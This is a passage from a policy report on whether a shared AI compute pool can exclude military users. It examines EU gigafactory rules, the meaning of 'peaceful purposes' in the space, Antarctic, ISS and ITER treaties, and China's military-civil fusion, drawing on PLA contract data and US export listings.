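PetaSC's policy for Discoverer dates from June 2026, five months after the new regulation, so PetaSC kept a ban that EU law no longer clearly required. Operators' terms are now the main barrier to military work, and they are easy to change. PetaSC can change its policy with the approval of its management team and chairman, and Vega gives its users two weeks' notice of changes. At CERN, by contrast, every member state would have to agree to a change in writing.

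### Does a civilian-only rule bind the gigafactories?

The gigafactories matter more than the current machines because they are larger. The Council's November note describes sites with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips each, compared with 25,000 in the largest EuroHPC machine for AI.

The January regulation neither limits them to civilian work nor expressly admits armies. It leaves EuroHPC's Governing Board to set the conditions for using the EU's share of the computing time, including special rules for projects "related to security". The Commission's July 2025 proposal, in EU Monitor's *Artikelen bij COM(2025)414* (2025), had no such provision, so the governments must have added it during the autumn.

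The term "security" is undefined, and could mean protecting power grids from hackers or targeting software. Another paragraph of the same article mentions "security and defence interests", which suggests that "security" alone was not meant to include defence. But the December regulation makes it hard to argue that the EU wanted to exclude defence. The board could probably justify either reading.

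A single government would struggle to stop the board from choosing the wider one. The EU holds half of the votes on access conditions, and a decision needs its support plus that of at least 55% of the participating member states, representing at least 65% of their population. A neutral country could therefore lose the vote and end up helping to pay for a site that does defence work.

Even a strict civilian-only rule from the board would cover just a small part of each site. The EU may pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match that. Each gets computing time in proportion to its contribution. If the EU paid its maximum and the countries only matched it, the EU would control 17% of the time and the countries another 17%. The private consortium that built the site would get the remaining 66%.

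The regulation sets few limits on how that 66% is used. It requires eligibility conditions for users from outside the EU, and a committee of public funders must approve any access deal with a foreign entity that might threaten the EU's interests. The committee must also approve any significant change in a site's strategic purpose. That rule might apply to a gigafactory that devoted itself to arms makers, but would be unlikely to apply to one with a few military customers. A French or German missile manufacturer could presumably buy computing time like any other company.

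Some civilian-only conditions survive because they are attached to funding. A laboratory running a Horizon Europe project on a gigafactory must still keep the project civilian under the terms of its grant. EuroHPC could also write a civilian-only clause into its agreement with a particular site. But the regulation doesn't settle whether military use is allowed, and for most of the computing time, its rules depend much more on whether a user is foreign than on whether it is military.

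### Does admitting defence shut other countries out?

CERN's defenders say that excluding military work helped it attract members from around the world. If they are right, allowing defence work should narrow membership, and the December regulation offers some evidence that it does.

Under that regulation, the Digital Europe Programme may, for security reasons, exclude organisations from calls for dual-use projects if they are based in associated countries, which are non-EU countries that take part in the programme, or if they are based in the EU but controlled from outside it. The programme may also restrict these organisations' "access to the capacities deployed" under such a call. If the EU paid for an AI service through a restricted dual-use call, a Berlin company controlled from outside the EU could be barred from helping to build the service and from using it. Any restriction must be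 proportionate and strictly necessary.

The rules for the Innovation Council make a better comparison, because they set different limits for civilian and military technology within the same fund.

| What the company develops | Who may get support |
|---|---|
| Civilian technology | Companies in the EU or any associated country |
| Technology with potential dual uses | The same companies, unless the fund limits a call to the EU or to named countries, or excludes foreign-controlled companies |
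| Critical defence technology | Companies in the EU, Ukraine, or associated countries in the European Economic Area, such as Norway; foreign-controlled companies in the EU or those associated countries need guarantees approved by the country where they are based |

Fewer countries can take part as the technology becomes more military. Britain and Switzerland both helped found CERN, but neither belongs to the European Economic Area, so a company based in either country can't get the defence funding.

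Defence is only one reason for these limits. Even when EuroHPC's rules called for a civilian focus, its machines were mainly for users in the EU and associated countries, and outsiders needed a special decision from the board. The gigafactory rules also restrict foreign companies from joining the consortia that build the sites. The Commission had proposed that the EU "may" impose such restrictions, and the governments changed this to "shall". The Council of the European Union said the change would protect the EU's strategic assets and autonomy as well as its security and defence. Governments worried about American or Chinese control of their AI infrastructure would probably have wanted some of these limits even for purely civilian sites.

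The December regulation also opened the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research, to Ukraine. Canada has joined EuroHPC since the regulation passed, so the prospect of defence work evidently did not deter it.

The evidence is also limited because most of these provisions restrict companies in particular calls. None of them removes a country from EuroHPC, and the power to exclude foreign-controlled companies from dual-use projects is optional. The provisions do show that once a shared programme includes defence, its members start checking who owns the other participants. This causes the EU fairly little difficulty, since most of its partners are allies. It would cause much more in a pool meant to include both the United States and China, where each would have good reason to exclude the other's companies from anything military.

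### Russia's war and the price of a second machine

The main argument for the change is that the war in Ukraine means the EU can no longer afford to keep civilian and military funding strictly separate. The legislators cite a high risk of conventional military threats to the EU and call for an urgent increase in defence research and infrastructure. They add that defence companies struggle to raise private money and that the European Defence Fund is too small, inflexible and slow to make up for it. Companies whose products have both civilian and military uses had also been unsure which EU programmes they could apply to.

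The other argument for sharing a site is cost. A gigafactory would cost €3 billion to €5 billion, according to the Council's November note. The EU plans to contribute about €4.1 billion to all of EuroHPC's work, so a second site just for defence could cost as much as that entire contribution. A shared site would also suit armies that need a lot of computing for a few months and little for the rest of the year.

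The saving would be smaller than it appears from these figures, because secret work needs its own protected equipment, staff and network. An army could not use a machine like Discoverer, where every user can see the names of everyone else's projects. The EU's definition of a gigafactory does include "dedicated secure cloud user access environments", which might be enough for commercially sensitive work and some defence work. Governments would probably still want separate machines for their most secret data, and would then pay for both.

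Critics of military research in civilian institutions can answer both arguments. The drawbacks that opponents listed at DESY, such as secrecy and restricted entry, would affect everyone at a site, including researchers who don't work on military projects. A critic could add that the EU could already help in an emergency, because Article 17(9) let it claim supercomputer time for defence without opening the programmes any further.

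Article 17(9) works for a government that needs to run an urgent calculation, but a start-up that makes drone software can't ask the EU to declare its work essential to European defence every time it wants to train a model.

Critics may also fear that the military will crowd out science, though this seems unlikely at the gigafactories at first. If defence projects took a tenth of the EU's 17% share of a site, they would use less than 2% of the site. The restrictions on foreign companies are a bigger worry because they can affect who builds a site and who may use it, even if the military share stays tiny.

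The legislators justified the Innovation Council's exception by citing extraordinary circumstances, told the Commission to monitor its use, and left open the rules for the EU's next long-term budget, so both sides will have to argue about at least part of this again.

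## May an army or security agency use a shared facility for peaceful work?

The EU's gigafactory rules leave "security" undefined, and several older treaties do the same with "peaceful purposes". Some states take "peaceful" to mean non-military, while others take it to mean non-aggressive, which lets armies take part as long as they don't threaten or attack anyone. If a compute pool's treaty promised peaceful use without defining it, the pool's staff could not tell an air force whether it was eligible.

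### How "peaceful" came to include armies

The dispute dates to October 1957. Less than a week after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, the American representative at the United Nations proposed an inspection system to ensure that all space launches had exclusively peaceful and scientific purposes. The Soviet Union refused. According to Grunert (2021), in *The “Peaceful Use” of Outer Space?*, the Americans then backed away from the proposal, mainly because it would have hindered the satellites they wanted for spying on Soviet activities.

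A 1959 American space policy called for a study to find the definition of "peaceful" that would best serve the country's interests. In 1962 Senator Albert Gore Sr., speaking for the United States, told the UN that the word meant "non-aggressive and beneficial". He said the test of a space activity was whether it complied with the UN Charter and other international law, not whether it was military. The Charter prohibits the threat or use of force but leaves states a right of self-defence.

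The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did not settle the matter. It reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes" and forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres there. In Earth orbit it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, so, according to Grunert, a state may lawfully put a conventional weapon into orbit.

Every American administration since Jimmy Carter's has issued a space policy that endorses peaceful purposes and defines them to include military, intelligence or national security work. Grunert, a US Air Force lawyer, concedes that this definition is too broad to meaningfully constrain the United States, but adds that most spacefaring states now agree with it. But Cesari, Blount and Salmeri, in *Peaceful Purposes*, call the phrase ambiguous and sometimes contested, and Kilibarda, writing on an International Committee of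 the Red Cross blog, argues for a more pacifist reading of space law.

Reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" would admit most of what a defence ministry might want from a compute pool. The ministry could train a drone-vision model by arguing that it needs drones to defend its territory. It could train a model to steer interceptors toward incoming missiles, and its intelligence service could sort intercepted messages. It could not use the pool to plan an invasion, but no ministry would disclose that purpose in its application. A targeting model works equally well for defence and attack, and reviewers would have to decide years before anyone knew how it would be used, so they would probably refuse almost nothing.

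The non-military reading would exclude the drone model and the interceptors. It would also exclude the intercepts if the members counted spying as military. It doesn't settle whether the air force's storm-forecasting model would be allowed, because "non-military" can describe either the applicant or the work.

### What three other treaties allow

*The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1959) sets a purpose-based bar but no user-based bar. Article I allows states to use Antarctica for peaceful purposes only and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", including bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Its next paragraph allows military personnel and equipment for scientific research "or for any other peaceful purpose". A navy can therefore ship scientists and their fuel to a research station, but it can't hold an exercise there.

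The treaty attaches three safeguards to this permission. Each state must give the others advance notice of any military personnel or equipment it sends. Scientists must make their results freely available as far as practicable. Each of the treaty's main parties may also appoint its own citizens as observers, who can go anywhere in Antarctica at any time and inspect every station, ship and aircraft there. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the treaty at the height of the Cold War.

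A pool could easily copy the first two duties. The storm modellers would register as air force staff and publish their model. Inspection is harder to copy. An observer can see whether an Antarctic station has gun emplacements, but in a computing centre would see only racks of chips and have to read users' code and data to learn more. The observer would also work for another member's government, perhaps a rival's, which was tolerable in Antarctica because research stations had few secrets.

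The agreement on the International Space Station has a looser rule, under which the partner that supplied a part of the station decides whether any proposed use of that part is peaceful. The partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states that counts as one. The agreement, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), describes a "civil" station "for peaceful purposes" but defines neither term.

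Each partner can keep military work out of its own module but not out of other partners' modules. For example, if an American agency wants to test a missile-warning sensor in a Japanese laboratory module, Japan decides whether the test is peaceful and may refuse it. If the agency uses an American module, the United States decides, and Japan cannot invoke the clause to deny the Americans resources from the station's shared infrastructure, such as electricity.

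Partners may also barter or sell their shares of the station, but all of them must agree before an outsider can use it. The consensus rule therefore protects partners from unwelcome outsiders much better than it protects them from one another.

This worked on the station partly because each module is physically separate and has an owner. The nearest equivalent for compute would be to let each state judge the use of its own share, but a large training job may run across chips that a dozen states paid for. If those states interpret "peaceful" differently, the agreement has no rule for choosing which of them decides.

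The treaty for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is the one most like what a large compute pool might need, because its members include China, Russia, India and the United States, as well as Japan, South Korea and the European Atomic Energy Community. Article 20 of the treaty, available on EUR-Lex, requires the organisation and its members to use any material, equipment or technology they generate or receive under the agreement "solely for peaceful purposes". They may not pass any of it to a third party for nuclear weapons or "any non-peaceful purposes".

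The restriction still applies when the technology leaves the facility. It also continues after the project ends, since France must keep observing Article 20 after it takes over the site for dismantling. But members may use technology they acquired or developed independently however they like. Nuclear-armed states probably would not have signed without that exemption.

Under the ITER rule, a model trained at a shared compute facility would count as technology generated there, so a member could not install it in a missile. However, the member could train a similar model at home and claim it was developed independently. Its engineers would have learned at the shared facility which methods worked, and it would be very hard to prove where that knowledge came from. Like CERN, ITER must publish its scientific results, though only after allowing time for patents and similar protection.

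Article 20 does not define "peaceful" either. It requires ITER's council to establish a policy on peaceful uses and non-proliferation, so the members deferred part of the dispute. CERN's founders avoided this dispute by writing "military requirements" instead.

### The European Space Agency changes its mind

The meaning of a peaceful-purposes clause can change without an amendment, as happened recently at the European Space Agency (ESA). ESA's founding convention commits it to cooperation "for exclusively peaceful purposes", and ESA still displays that wording as its official purpose.

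Johann-Dietrich Wörner, then director general of the European Space Agency, told a conference in Helsinki that he would normally agree that defence was peaceful. But he said the agency's member states had a "rather radical interpretation" of what counts as peaceful, "and therefore we are not working on any military project at all," the Jersey Evening Post reported.

His successor, Josef Aschbacher, was planning a military-grade reconnaissance network by October 2025. When Posaner (2025) asked him about the convention for *European Space Agency launches into defence with military satellite plan*, Aschbacher replied that it needed no change, because the members had discussed the wording at length and now took "peaceful purposes" to cover defence. He said the best proof was that they had asked him to propose a programme.

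A month later, ministers met in Bremen and approved a space security programme. Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new 'non-aggressive' space security initiative* (2025) puts its budget at €1.35 billion, about 6% of the €22.3 billion the ministers approved in total. ESA (2025) announced "a historic change" that gave it a clear mandate to apply space technology to "non-aggressive defence purposes". ESA (2025) also showed reporters a line from the ministers' resolution about developing space systems "for security and defence". The programme will supply intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, according to a speech that ESA published.

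ESA has since played down the change, telling Parsonson in *Europe in Space* that the agency and its members had "consistently" understood the phrase to prohibit only aggressive activities. That is hard to reconcile with Wörner's remark, or with ESA's own talk of a historic change. But some evidence supports ESA's account. A paper carried by UNOOSA (2018), the UN's office for space affairs, says the phrase should follow international law, including the UN Charter. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer whom Parsonson interviewed, says ESA programmes have included security work for at least twenty years. Perhaps ESA always built some things that armies could use, and later became more willing to build things for them.

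Either way, no parliament had to ratify anything. Parsonson argues that ESA can follow whatever interpretation its members agree on. A unanimity rule for amendments, like CERN's, would not have stopped this, because nobody proposed an amendment. ESA's members probably found it easier to agree because most are allies facing the same threat from Russia. In a pool that included the United States and China, members would be much less likely to agree on an interpretation, and each might apply its own to its own projects.

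Funding has begun to shift in line with the new reading. According to Parsonson, ministers pledged about €167 million for one part of the security programme, for which ESA had requested €100 million, and just over €2.9 billion for human and robotic exploration, for which it had requested €3.7 billion. He fears that defence will take money from exploration. The figures are weak evidence of this, since exploration still received more than the €2.7 billion of the previous three years, but he is right that a programme with no military use is now harder to justify. Key4biz's *Spazio, Aschbacher (Esa): “Autonomia è urgenza per l’Europa”* reports that a growing share of national contributions comes from defence ministries, which will presumably expect something in return. In April 2026, ESA and the EU's defence agency agreed to study what Europe's armed forces need from Earth observation, according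 to The Brussels Times' *ESA, EDA join forces to boost Europe’s Earth observation capabilities* (2026).

One ESA arrangement might appeal to a pool's neutral members. Every ESA member must pay for the science programme, but states choose whether to subscribe to others, such as exploration, and they have been subscribing to the security programme on the same basis. Austria, Ireland and Switzerland can therefore belong to ESA without necessarily paying for reconnaissance satellites.

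### When the air force is the weather service

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is a pooled computing centre with a single subject, funded jointly by European states. Its staff run a global forecast for the national weather services, which can also use some of the centre's computing time for their own work. In most member countries the national weather service is civilian, but Italy has run its service through the air force.

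A user-based bar would therefore shut out the people who forecast Italy's floods. It would admit the same forecasters if the government moved them to a civilian ministry, even if their work stayed the same. The Antarctic rule is more sensible here because it depends only on whether the military staff are doing peaceful work.

The weather forecasts help the air force fly combat missions, but the other members have three reasons to tolerate this. First, they receive the same forecasts, so none of them is at a disadvantage. Second, the air force needs no special product, only forecasts that a civilian service would have to make anyway. Third, forecasters have little to hide, because storm warnings are meant to be heard.

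A military weather service could also ask to model how a cloud of nerve agent would drift across a particular city, or how the atmosphere over a neighbour's coast would bend radar beams. The staff, the machine and much of the code would be the same as for the storm forecast. Even then the purpose would be ambiguous, because a civil defence office might want the nerve-agent model to plan an evacuation. Members who let a military weather service use the facility should therefore approve particular jobs rather than the service as a whole.

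However, reviewers at a weather centre are meteorologists assessing meteorology, so they would notice a strange request. Reviewers at a general AI facility would lack this advantage, because they might receive applications for a protein model, a chatbot or a system that reads licence plates.

### Security agencies, task by task

The two readings of "peaceful" are less helpful for security agencies, because many are legally civilian and much of their work has nothing to do with war. An agency's name is not much help either, since the same organisation may both protect hospitals and break into foreign ministries. It makes more sense to look at what an agency wants to use the facility for.

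**Disaster relief** is the easiest peaceful use to admit. An army that models which roads will survive a flood can get its trucks to stranded people faster, and it often has more trucks and helicopters than anyone else. The best objection is that a map of roads that can carry heavy trucks also shows where tanks can go. Posaner describes the planned European imaging satellites as serving both militaries and disaster managers, so this overlap is deliberate. But the army can publish the map, which gives a rival the same information.

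A cyber agency might also want to train a model that spots intruders in hospital networks. It may understand the attackers better than any hospital does, and patients in every member state could benefit. The EU's 2021 rules for EuroHPC counted cybersecurity as a civilian application. But a model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in a foreign power station's, and an agency that also attacks other countries has a reason to keep the most useful flaws secret. The members could require the agency to report every flaw it finds to the software's maker within a fixed time. An agency that refused would probably have another use for the model in mind.

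**Testing AI models for danger** raises a similar but more serious problem. To find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, testers have to try to get that help from it, and someone who knows about such weapons has to judge the answer. Governments keep much of that expertise in security agencies. The tests would also protect every member, but if the model does help, the test produces dangerous information, and to an outsider the work looks a lot like weapons research. A team from several countries would be more reassuring than one country's agency, but more people would see the dangerous answers.

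States also need to **check arms-control compliance**. An agency could train a model to search satellite images for undeclared missile silos, or for secret computing centres if a compute cap were in force. Treaties are worth more when cheating is hard, and even the Antarctic Treaty lets its parties observe the continent from the air. But a list of a country's missile silos is also a list of targets. American spy satellites began as a way to gather intelligence on the Soviet Union, and a country under observation cannot easily tell whether the observer is checking compliance or choosing targets. A joint body that gave its findings to every member, including the accused one, would be easier to trust than a national agency.

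**Policing** is a civilian job in most countries, and few governments would object to, for example, a model that recognises images of child abuse so that officers don't have to look at thousands of them. But members would have to agree on what a crime is. Blasphemy, homosexuality and insulting the president are offences in some countries but not in others. A pool could limit police work to acts that are crimes in every member state and require an order from an independent court, though members might disagree about which courts are independent.

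**Surveillance of dissidents** could count as "peaceful" under both readings. A secret police force identifying protesters from street cameras is not an army and isn't attacking another state, so it could pass a non-military test and a non-aggressive one. Its government would argue that keeping order at home is its own affair, that foreigners have no business reviewing its laws, and that some of the people outsiders call dissidents plant bombs. The last point is sometimes true, but it justifies investigating bombers, which the rules on policing would cover, not tracking a whole crowd. Other members would be paying to help a government frighten its critics. Preventing this would require a rule about human rights as well as one about war, and authoritarian members might refuse to sign it.

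There is a reasonable argument for counting **foreign intelligence** as peaceful work. A government that can see that its neighbour is not preparing to attack has less reason to attack first, and American space policy has treated intelligence as peaceful since the Carter administration. But in a pool of twenty states, a service's targets would very likely include some of the other nineteen, and those states would be helping to pay for the service to read their own messages.

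**Offensive hacking** is the clearest case for refusing access, whatever the agency calls itself. Shutting down an enemy's radar with code may kill fewer people than bombing it, and a state under attack can claim a right to do so. The work would then be allowed if "peaceful" means "non-aggressive". But the code could escape and spread to machines that nobody meant to attack, and the same technique works on hospitals and power grids. Members also cannot ensure that a state that develops such a tool for self-defence will use it only for that.

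### Why secrecy matters more than the name

The tasks that are hardest to admit are mostly those that an agency has to hide from the other members.

| Task | What the agency would need to hide | Could it show the other members? |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief | Very little | Yes |
| Protecting hospitals | Patient records, and flaws that nobody has fixed yet | Mostly, after the repairs |
| Testing AI models for danger | Dangerous answers and how testers got them | Conclusions yes, details only to a few people |
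| Checking arms-control compliance | Some sources of information | Findings yes, sources often not |
| Policing | Evidence and the names of suspects | Rarely before a trial |
| Surveillance of dissidents | Whom it is watching, and why | Not willingly |
| Foreign intelligence | Targets, sources and methods | No, because some of them may be targets |
| Offensive hacking | The flaws it plans to exploit | No, because the owners would fix them |

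Secrecy makes a purpose-based ban like Discoverer's hard to enforce at each stage. An intelligence service can't describe its project honestly to foreign reviewers, and if the description is vague, staff can't check whether the jobs match it. The service will never publish its results, so nobody can check afterwards either. Members would have to trust the service's account, and most would not trust a rival's intelligence service.

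Pools admit companies that have secrets, but a company has a legal remedy if an auditor leaks them. A car maker can show its design to an auditor who promises not to tell its competitors, and if the auditor breaks the promise, the company can sue over the money it loses. An intelligence service has no such remedy, and the auditor may be a citizen of a country the service is spying on.

Close allies could perhaps get round this problem by appointing a small panel of security-cleared reviewers they all trust. The United States and China seem unlikely to agree on who should sit on such a panel. A separate partition would not solve the problem by itself, because it would hide the work from members who want to check it as well as from other users.

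An army that is willing to work openly, as armies do in Antarctica, is therefore much easier to host than a civilian agency that insists on secrecy. But openness doesn't make every project acceptable. A government could use the facility to identify protesters, then publish their names and faces to frighten the rest.

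## What is military-civil fusion, and how far does it blur the line?

Staff at a pool with a civilian-only rule have to tell civilian applicants from military ones. This is harder with Chinese applicants because of *military-civil fusion*, China's state policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and infrastructure so that each serves the other. Some American politicians say the policy requires every Chinese company to share its technology with the army. If they are right, a pool with a civilian-only rule could not admit any Chinese applicant, and China would have little reason to join.

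### An old policy with a changing name

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged China's state-owned arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods, which would help the economy and make the arms makers more efficient. Officials called this *junmin jiehe*, or civil-military integration. President Hu Jintao introduced the newer term, *junmin ronghe* (military-civil fusion), in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Deng mainly wanted arms makers to help the civilian economy, while Xi Jinping also wants the military to draw on civilian companies and universities.

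Xi made fusion a national strategy. By September 2017 he was chairing a Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development, which adopted a plan for the defence industry at its second full meeting, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses integrated military, civilian development* (2017). A month later the Communist Party wrote fusion into its constitution, alongside strategies such as revitalising the countryside. CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that Xi took these steps because earlier reforms had stalled.

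The government's plan for fusion in science from 2016 to 2020, *“十三五”科技军民融合发展专项规划*, lists what officials saw as earlier achievements. These include shared platforms for research equipment, joint research institutes and technology parks, as well as large projects such as crewed spaceflight, the BeiDou navigation satellites and the Tianhe-2 supercomputer. The introduction to CSET's English translation, *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development*, describes fusion as a two-way flow of technology and other resources between the military and civilian sectors.

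In December 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a guideline to let more private capital into military enterprises. It also called for the military and civilian sectors to share more resources and for closer integration of major military test facilities, according to Xinhua's *China to allow more private capital in military industry* (2017). *More military technologies targeted for civilian sector to boost economy* (Hu Yongqi, *China Daily*, 2017) presents the guideline mainly as a way to create new industries from military inventions.

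Beijing has since changed its vocabulary again and now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public, according to McFaul and colleagues. They don't know why, but they think Beijing's goals for the defence sector are the same. Fritz, in *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, found that Chinese academics' choice of terms followed the same pattern as the government's five-year plans. A university that drops the phrase from its website may therefore be following the government's change in wording while still doing military work.

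### How the two sectors meet

**Joint laboratories** are common at universities. According to CNAS, several hundred Chinese universities take military money, teach military students, do defence research or have set up laboratories for it. The state agency for the defence industry also supports a growing number of these universities through "joint construction" programmes. Some companies have similar arrangements. The search company Baidu reportedly worked on AI for military command in a joint laboratory with China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics.

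**Procurement** brings in smaller firms. Since 2015 the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has been opening public platforms where private companies can bid for contracts. More than 35 investment funds for fusion have appeared since then, with planned capital of about $68.5 billion. CNAS doubts that this money has achieved much, because some funds may have claimed more than they raised and others may pass money back to state-owned arms makers.

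**Shared infrastructure** includes laboratories, test sites and computers. It matters most for a compute pool because a national computing centre could apply for time for users whom the pool's staff never meet.

**Talent** moves between the sectors through universities that train officers and through people who change jobs. The founder of Sichuan Tengden, a drone company, had helped design fighter jets at a state-owned aircraft institute. His company received large investments from two regional governments and later sold the PLA Rocket Force a complete military drone.

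### Who wins the army's AI contracts?

The best public evidence on how far fusion reaches into AI comes from McFaul and colleagues, who collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used language models to find the notices and extract the winners and prices, and checked a sample by hand. They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract, but classified only the 338 that had won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations.

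Companies that reported no state ownership made up 243 of those 338 and won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions did. Another 224 contracts went to research institutions outside the traditional defence network, which the study identifies as the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close military ties.

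Together, these newer suppliers won 988 contracts, or about 35% of the total. That figure is rough, and would probably rise if someone classified the organisations with a single contract, since many of them may also be small private firms. It would fall if companies that have no declared state owner but have worked for the army for years counted as part of the traditional arms industry. Chinese ownership is often opaque, and McFaul and colleagues say many of these companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

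State-owned companies, however, won the most by value. Among the 338 organisations, they won $242.9 million in contracts with published prices, compared with $100.8 million for companies without declared state ownership and $43.4 million for research institutions. Their average contract was more than four times as large as either of the other groups'. The army still seems to give its largest AI contracts to suppliers it knows.

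A pool's reviewers would worry most about the universities. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, rates Chinese universities by their military links. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, it rated 29 as high or very high risk. The other 22 had lower ratings or were not in its tracker. East China Normal University, which it rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. A reviewer who relied on the rating would probably have treated the university as civilian.

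These numbers can't show how much of China's military AI comes from civilians. The study covers only public notices, so it misses classified work, and its broad definition of AI includes virtual reality and logistics systems. The contracts with published prices came to $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. McFaul and colleagues also can't tell whether the fusion policy caused the pattern. An army that wanted good speech recognition might have turned to private AI companies without any national strategy.

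### Why most firms may still be civilian

CNAS calls fusion "primarily aspirational". Its report cites Chinese experts who estimated in 2019 that only 2% of China's private high-tech companies did defence work, up from less than 1% in 2010, and that most of these played supporting roles. In 2016 only about 1,000 private companies held the certificate needed to develop or make advanced weapons systems.

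Companies have business reasons to avoid military work. They can often make more money from civilian customers, state-owned arms makers still protect their monopolies, and military contracts require licences and compliance with confidentiality rules. Companies with foreign investors can't get the necessary licences, although officials might make exceptions. Those that sell abroad also risk losing foreign customers if they work openly with the army.

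The CNAS and CSET findings are compatible because they measure different things. If a country had 10,000 high-tech companies and 200 of them supplied the army, 98% of the companies would do no military work, but the other 2% could still win most of the army's AI contracts. A pool's reviewers need to know how likely an applicant is to do military work, so the share of companies matters more to them than the share of contracts.

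However, 2% would be too low an estimate for a pool's applicants. It is seven years old, and the applicants would not be a random sample of high-tech companies, because they would include the strongest AI laboratories, which armies also want to hire. Tsinghua University, one of China's best-known centres of AI research, won seven contracts in the CSET dataset, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

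Expert opinion has also moved a little since the CNAS report. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a US government commission that fusion was a consequential part of Beijing's strategy to catch up with the United States and then overtake it. She thought it might have the most effect in new fields, including AI. Her judgement is about where the policy is heading and doesn't mean that most companies already take part.

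### The supercomputing centres

China's national supercomputing centres are the closest case to a compute pool with both civilian and military users, although a single country owns them. Between 2015 and 2021 the US government put seven of them on its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. It also listed several organisations that build supercomputers or design their chips.

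The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, gave its reasons for additions to the Entity List in *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) and *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021).

| Year | Newly listed organisations | What the US government alleged | Supporting facts it published |
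|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin; the National University of Defense Technology | The supercomputers "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities" | The university built the machines with American chips |
| 2019 | The supercomputer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, among others | Military uses of Sugon's machines; the institute's support for military modernisation | Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers; a PLA research institute owned the Wuxi institute |
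| 2021 | Centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; three chip companies | Support for military actors, military modernisation "and/or" weapons of mass destruction | None about any particular centre |

The nuclear allegation is plausible, because a state can use computers to simulate warhead explosions and improve its bombs without testing them. But the 2015 notice does not identify any simulation, user or date. The government did not have to prove that a simulation took place, because it can list an organisation if it has reasonable cause to believe that the organisation poses a significant risk of becoming involved in harmful activities.

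The 2021 allegation is even harder to assess, since "and/or" leaves open which of the four centres did what. The wording could cover both a centre that gave an army laboratory some computing time for weather forecasting and one that helped design a warhead. The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), repeats the general charge of supporting China's military modernisation. The government may have better evidence that is secret, but a pool that includes China could hardly exclude an applicant on evidence that only the United States had seen.

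There is firmer evidence of a military connection. A defence university built the Tianhe machines, and China's plan lists Tianhe-2 as a fusion project. But the plan also lists moon missions, so the label doesn't show that anyone used the computer for nuclear weapons.

The centres also have links to civilian science. The Guangzhou centre's listed address is Sun Yat-sen University, and one of the Zhengzhou centre's listed addresses is a room in a university institute for drug research. The drug researchers have probably used the Zhengzhou machine, though an address can't prove what ran on it.

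Listing a whole centre affects every user, so a chemist there working on antibiotics loses access to new American chips, as does any weapons designer. A compute pool could be more precise by admitting named research teams instead of giving blocks of time to national centres. A centre given a million chip-hours would choose the users itself, and the pool's staff would see only one customer. If the chemist applied directly, the staff could check who she was and what she wanted to run.

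They would still need to check names carefully. According to the 2019 notice, after the defence university was listed in 2015, it kept buying equipment under a variant of its Chinese name, using four addresses that were not on the list.

### Does the power to compel a firm make it military?

Mike Pence, then US vice president, said that by law and presidential fiat, companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military". If that is true, checking individual teams would be pointless, because the state could order even an honest civilian company to hand over its work.

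CNAS found no law that required companies to take part in fusion. The party constitution binds only party members and mentions fusion as one of several strategies. China's legislature had a draft law on fusion by 2018 but made little progress on it over the next two years. Other laws are broader. Article 11 of the 2015 National Security Law, for example, requires citizens, companies and other organisations to safeguard national security. CNAS considers such provisions too vague to support a system of compulsory technology transfer, but concedes that officials could plausibly stretch them to demand help from a company.

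More importantly, CNAS also concedes that the party-state does not need a law to force a company to give up technology the army badly wants. The company has much less chance of stopping this in court or through the press than it would in a democracy. So the first half of the argument is mostly right.

But the state has relied much more on contracts and subsidies than on orders, and for decades few private companies did any defence work even though the state already had that power. Companies have also resisted government requests for data. When the internet regulator asked the taxi-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi stalled, then delivered it printed on paper, which made it much harder to use. Alibaba and Tencent initially refused to give customer data to the central bank. These examples are only moderately reassuring, since all three requests came from civilian regulators and a company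 might find it harder to stall the army.

CNAS adds that coercion is a poor way to build weapons, because a complex system has thousands of suppliers who must cooperate willingly. That argument applies better to a fighter jet than to AI, because a trained model is a set of files that a company could hand over in an afternoon. The army would still need engineers to adapt the model, but it would have skipped training, the stage that needs the most computing power.

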